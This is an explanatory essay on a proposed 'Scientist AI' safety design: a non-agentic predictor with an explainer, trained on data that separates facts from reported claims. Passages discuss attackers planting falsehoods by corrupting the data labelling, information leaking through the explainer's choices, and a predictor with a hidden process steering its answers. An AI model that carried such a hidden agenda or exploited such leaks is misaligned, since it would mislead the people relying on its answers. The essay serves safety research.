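Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, made this idea precise. They start with a set of valid statements, which assert something definite about the world in natural language, mathematics or code. Every statement s names a variable v_s that is 1 if s is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, though nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" aren't valid, but adding context can make them valid, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

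A causal model W works like the structural causal models in the first section, with a finite set of direct causes, or parents, for each variable. The equation, or mechanism, for "the bus is late" might be

late := N₁ or (closed and N₂)

where "closed" stands for "the bridge is closed", N₁ is true 20% of the time and N₂ is true 87.5% of the time. The bus is then late on 20% of days when the bridge is open and 90% of days when it is closed. There are infinitely many statements, so W can't be a list of such equations. Bengio and colleagues define it as a program that takes a statement and returns its mechanism.

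Nobody knows which W is right, so each candidate is itself a true-or-false variable. The system starts with a prior that favours short programs and updates it on a dataset Dₙ. The target for any question is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

which is the probability of statement y, given the context x and all the data. If two theories explain the data equally well, the posterior averages over them.

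Several of the assumptions from 2020 return in a new form. A variable can have any finite number of parents, so the design relies mostly on a preference for short programs to do what Bengio once assigned to a sparse factor graph. General rules also return, because every statement about the future has to share its mechanism with some statement about the past, so that rain in 2030, for example, must follow the same laws as rain in 2020.

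The choice of directed causes is more surprising, since Goyal and Bengio had argued for factor graphs. One of their objections to directed causes was that a table for wet grass doubles in size with each new cause. A program avoids this, because each new cause adds only one item to "rain or sprinkler or dew". Their other objection, about quantities that determine each other, still applies, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they will probably need a formalism that handles such constraints better.

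### How a written claim leads to a prediction

Most text consists of things people said, which may be false. Before training, a process called contextualisation sorts the data into two kinds of record and marks each kind with its own syntax. It records direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as communication acts, each with its source and date. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain group published this claim in a certain year, which is true even though the claim is false.

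The design uses two networks. The Predictor takes a context and a statement and returns a probability. The Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements that might help explain the case, and can also propose how they depend on each other, but it doesn't decide whether they are true. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare this division of labor to a proof system in which a powerful but untrusted prover offers arguments to a limited but trustworthy verifier. It also resembles the split between the attention network and the verifier in Bengio's 2017 mechanism.

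Suppose that somebody called A posts a message at 7 a.m. that the bridge is closed, and a commuter asks whether the 8 o'clock bus will be late. With some invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. Contextualisation records the message as "A wrote at 7 a.m. that the bridge is closed".
2. The Explainer proposes latent statements. A fixed rule requires it to include "the bridge is closed", because that is what A claimed. It could add others, such as "A is joking".
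3. The Predictor estimates whether the bridge is closed. Say this happens on 10% of mornings, and A would post the message with probability 0.8 if the bridge were closed and 0.02 if it were open. The probability that it is closed is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.018), or 82%.
4. The Predictor estimates that the bus is late with probability 0.9 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open. The weighted average is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 77%.

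A real Predictor would produce such estimates with a neural network, without anyone supplying the formula. Many latent statements have too many combinations of truth values to add up (ten statements have 1,024), so the system would repeatedly draw truth values for them at random and average the answers. It can return the latent statements alongside the final number to explain it.

If B posts the same message after seeing the bridge independently, and is as reliable as A, the probability that the bridge is closed rises to 99%, but if B only copied A, it stays at 82%. An Explainer that proposes "B copied A" lets the Predictor weigh both possibilities. Bengio made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Even if a great many people say the Earth is flat, the model needn't be convinced, since a better explanation is that they belong to a group with a false belief.

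The rule in step 2 matters most during training. Without it, a network could learn to predict what people write without ever estimating whether it is true. The rule requires the Predictor to assign a probability to the claim itself, and training can adjust that probability according to how well it helps explain the data. This applies even in subjects such as history, where the data contain few verified facts.

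Bengio and colleagues say much less about how to train the Explainer. They want it to propose the most relevant statements, but a perfectly consistent Predictor would give the same final average whichever statements it used. A useful Explainer therefore has to find statements that correct the Predictor's mistakes, and they give no formula for rewarding that. So the design only partly solves Bengio's old problem of how to train attention.

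### One variable per sentence, one network for all of them

Each variable is local in the sense that one sentence stands for one proposition, but the network that estimates the probabilities can be as distributed as any other. Nothing in the design calls for a unit dedicated to "the bridge is closed". The network takes the sentence as input and uses the same weights for every sentence.

Unlike the whole-object code in the first section, this design needs no extra units for new sentences. "The cube is red" and "the ball is red" are separate variables, but their names share words, so the network can apply what it has learned about one to the other. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) used this overlap to explain how a model could estimate statements that never occurred in its data.

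The causal model is mostly implicit too. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer extracts its relevant fragments as questions arise, much as Bengio suggested in 2019 that a learner should create factors when it needs them. They also call these fragments an information bottleneck that predictions must pass through. That description seems too strong for the later version of the design, in which the Predictor may skip the Explainer and answer directly. Bengio and colleagues call these direct answers "system 1" and answers that use the Explainer "system 2". Only system 2 answers come with a verbal explanation.

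The network can assign inconsistent probabilities to sentences. For example, it might give "the bridge is closed" a probability of 82% and "the bridge is not closed" 25%, although the two should sum to 100%. Training is supposed to reduce such contradictions, but Bengio and colleagues accept that no real Predictor will match a single probability distribution exactly.

### Whether a variable keeps the meaning of its name

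In a concept bottleneck, the unit labelled "has wings" could turn out to detect crows. Similarly, in the Scientist AI design, "X is true" could come to mean something like "most people would say X". The two agree on much of the data, and most of the data consists of communication acts.

Bengio and colleagues reply with two assumptions, which they support with informal arguments. One is that facts will be central to the best explanations, because a single fact can account for many claims at once. In the bridge example, if ten people independently post that the bridge is closed, each as reliable as A, a model with a shared variable for the bridge gives the ten messages a probability of about 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰, or 1%. A model that treats the messages as unrelated gives 0.098¹⁰, which is over 100 million times smaller.

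But this only shows that the messages have a common cause. "There is a rumour that the bridge is closed" could explain them just as well. The data can separate the fact from the rumour only if they include something that depends on the bridge itself, such as traffic camera footage or a record of late buses. The argument is therefore convincing for bridges and chemical compounds but weaker for a dead politician's motives, where nearly all the evidence is what people said.

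Their other assumption is that the network will learn adequate meanings for its statements. They point out that the same words appear in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, so a variable with the wrong meaning would fit some of these badly and make the whole model more complicated. If a statement is still ambiguous, the Predictor should express this as uncertainty. They propose testing the assumption by using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim, and by checking whether answers stay the same after translation.

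When an audience member asked which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio named this one. He said that he had arguments against the meanings drifting but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested comparing the meanings with those of an ordinary language model. This comparison would catch large changes, but it would be less useful for telling "true" apart from "what people say", since ordinary language models are prone to confuse the two.

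The choice of latent statements could also carry hidden information. If the Explainer mentioned the bridge's age only when it predicted that the bus would be late, the Predictor could learn to predict lateness from the mention alone, whatever the bridge's age. Drawing true-or-false values removes the graded scores that leak information in concept bottlenecks, but it doesn't prevent this kind of leak. The consistency requirement should help, because the average shouldn't depend on which statement the Explainer picked.

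### Which sentences count as facts

All of this depends on contextualising the data first, but Bengio and colleagues specify only what contextualisation must achieve and give no algorithm for it. The boundary between facts and claims is also unsettled. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. But this is a conclusion from many studies, not a direct measurement or a theorem, so under the strict rule it should enter the data as a claim by researchers.

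The process must also recognise when somebody is making a claim, since only claims introduce a truth variable. "Red is the best color" expresses a preference, so there is no fact to estimate. "Torture is wrong" is harder, because philosophers disagree about whether such sentences can be true. Recording that somebody said it avoids the dispute in the data, but doesn't settle whether the Explainer should propose it as a latent fact. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value, and say that the system isn't guaranteed to arrive at moral truth.

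Another member of Bengio's audience worried that an attacker who knew about the labels could use them to plant falsehoods. Bengio answered that only data known to be true would get the factual label, and that a lie on a web page would count only as evidence that someone wrote it. This should stop a single lie from being labelled as fact, but Bengio and colleagues recognise that it doesn't protect against an attack on the labelling process.

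### Knowledge that doesn't reach the sentences

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report information it represents internally when its training data don't contain the answer. The Scientist AI makes part of this easier, because anyone can query a latent statement directly, in the syntax reserved for facts. Bengio and colleagues don't regard the problem as solved, because the network may have internal representations that the Explainer can't express and may have made inferences that never appear in its answers.

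This is the same gap between system 2 knowledge and intuitive knowledge. It was harmless in 2020, because Goyal and Bengio never expected people to be able to put their intuitive knowledge into words. It matters more in the Scientist AI design, whose safety is supposed to rest partly on explanations that people can inspect.

With enough data and computing power, Bengio expects that the system might answer "unknown" to something it could work out, but that its confident answers could be trusted. Most questions of interest, such as whether an action will cause harm, have no certain answer yet. For these, he would ask about the probability itself. "The probability of harm, given the data, is between 0.90 and 0.95" is a definite mathematical statement, even if the harm is uncertain. The argument depends on the Predictor approaching the ideal posterior, which Bengio and colleagues assume rather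 than prove.

They also argue that a hidden process steering the answers would have to show up in the explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors. Their safety theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can directly calculate either number in practice.

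### Learning causes by reading

Critics of the 2025 plan object that a system that never acts can't learn which causal model is right, because several models can fit the same correlations equally well. Interventions solved this problem in the altitude and temperature example. The objection holds for purely passive data, but the Scientist AI's dataset can include the results of experiments that other people performed, such as medical trials. Bengio and colleagues also rule out causes that come later than their effects. That rule doesn't help with altitude and temperature, which exist at the same time, but a record of somebody heating a village would help.

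Some models will fit the data equally well no matter how much is collected. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an object's mass in kilograms and in pounds. One program could compute the pounds from the kilograms and another the reverse, and no data would distinguish them. This case is harmless, but they don't assume that the data will always identify one causal model. They formally require only that a growing dataset eventually reveals as much about the model as all the observable statements could. If two models still make different predictions about an intervention, the Predictor should give an answer between them.

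To use a causal model, the Predictor must also distinguish observing a high temperature from causing one. Bengio and colleagues need this distinction mainly for the system's own answers, since announcing that a bus will be late may change who waits for it. They suggest marking interventions in the text and training on examples generated from fragments of causal models. However, the formal language in their paper doesn't yet include statements about interventions, which they leave for later.

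### Experiments so far

The paper's accuracy claims rest on assumptions that it recommends testing in a concrete system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, presents it as a mathematical framework. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that tests of each component were under way at increasing scales.

In the experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page, Fornasiere, Bengio and others disturbed the activations of existing language models while the models read a particular sentence, either by masking some activations or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence had been affected. All the models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, could locate it easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell masking from noise. This shows that language models can put some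 facts about their own internal state into words, which is relevant to how much an Explainer might be able to express. The experiment doesn't test whether contextualised training gives "X is true" the right meaning.

A full test would be expensive, because the design calls for training the Predictor from scratch on contextualised data. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment that fine-tunes an existing language model with the new data and objective. This could show whether the new training improves reasoning. But if the model failed to separate truth from common opinion, the failure might come from its earlier training on ordinary text, which taught it to imitate what people say.
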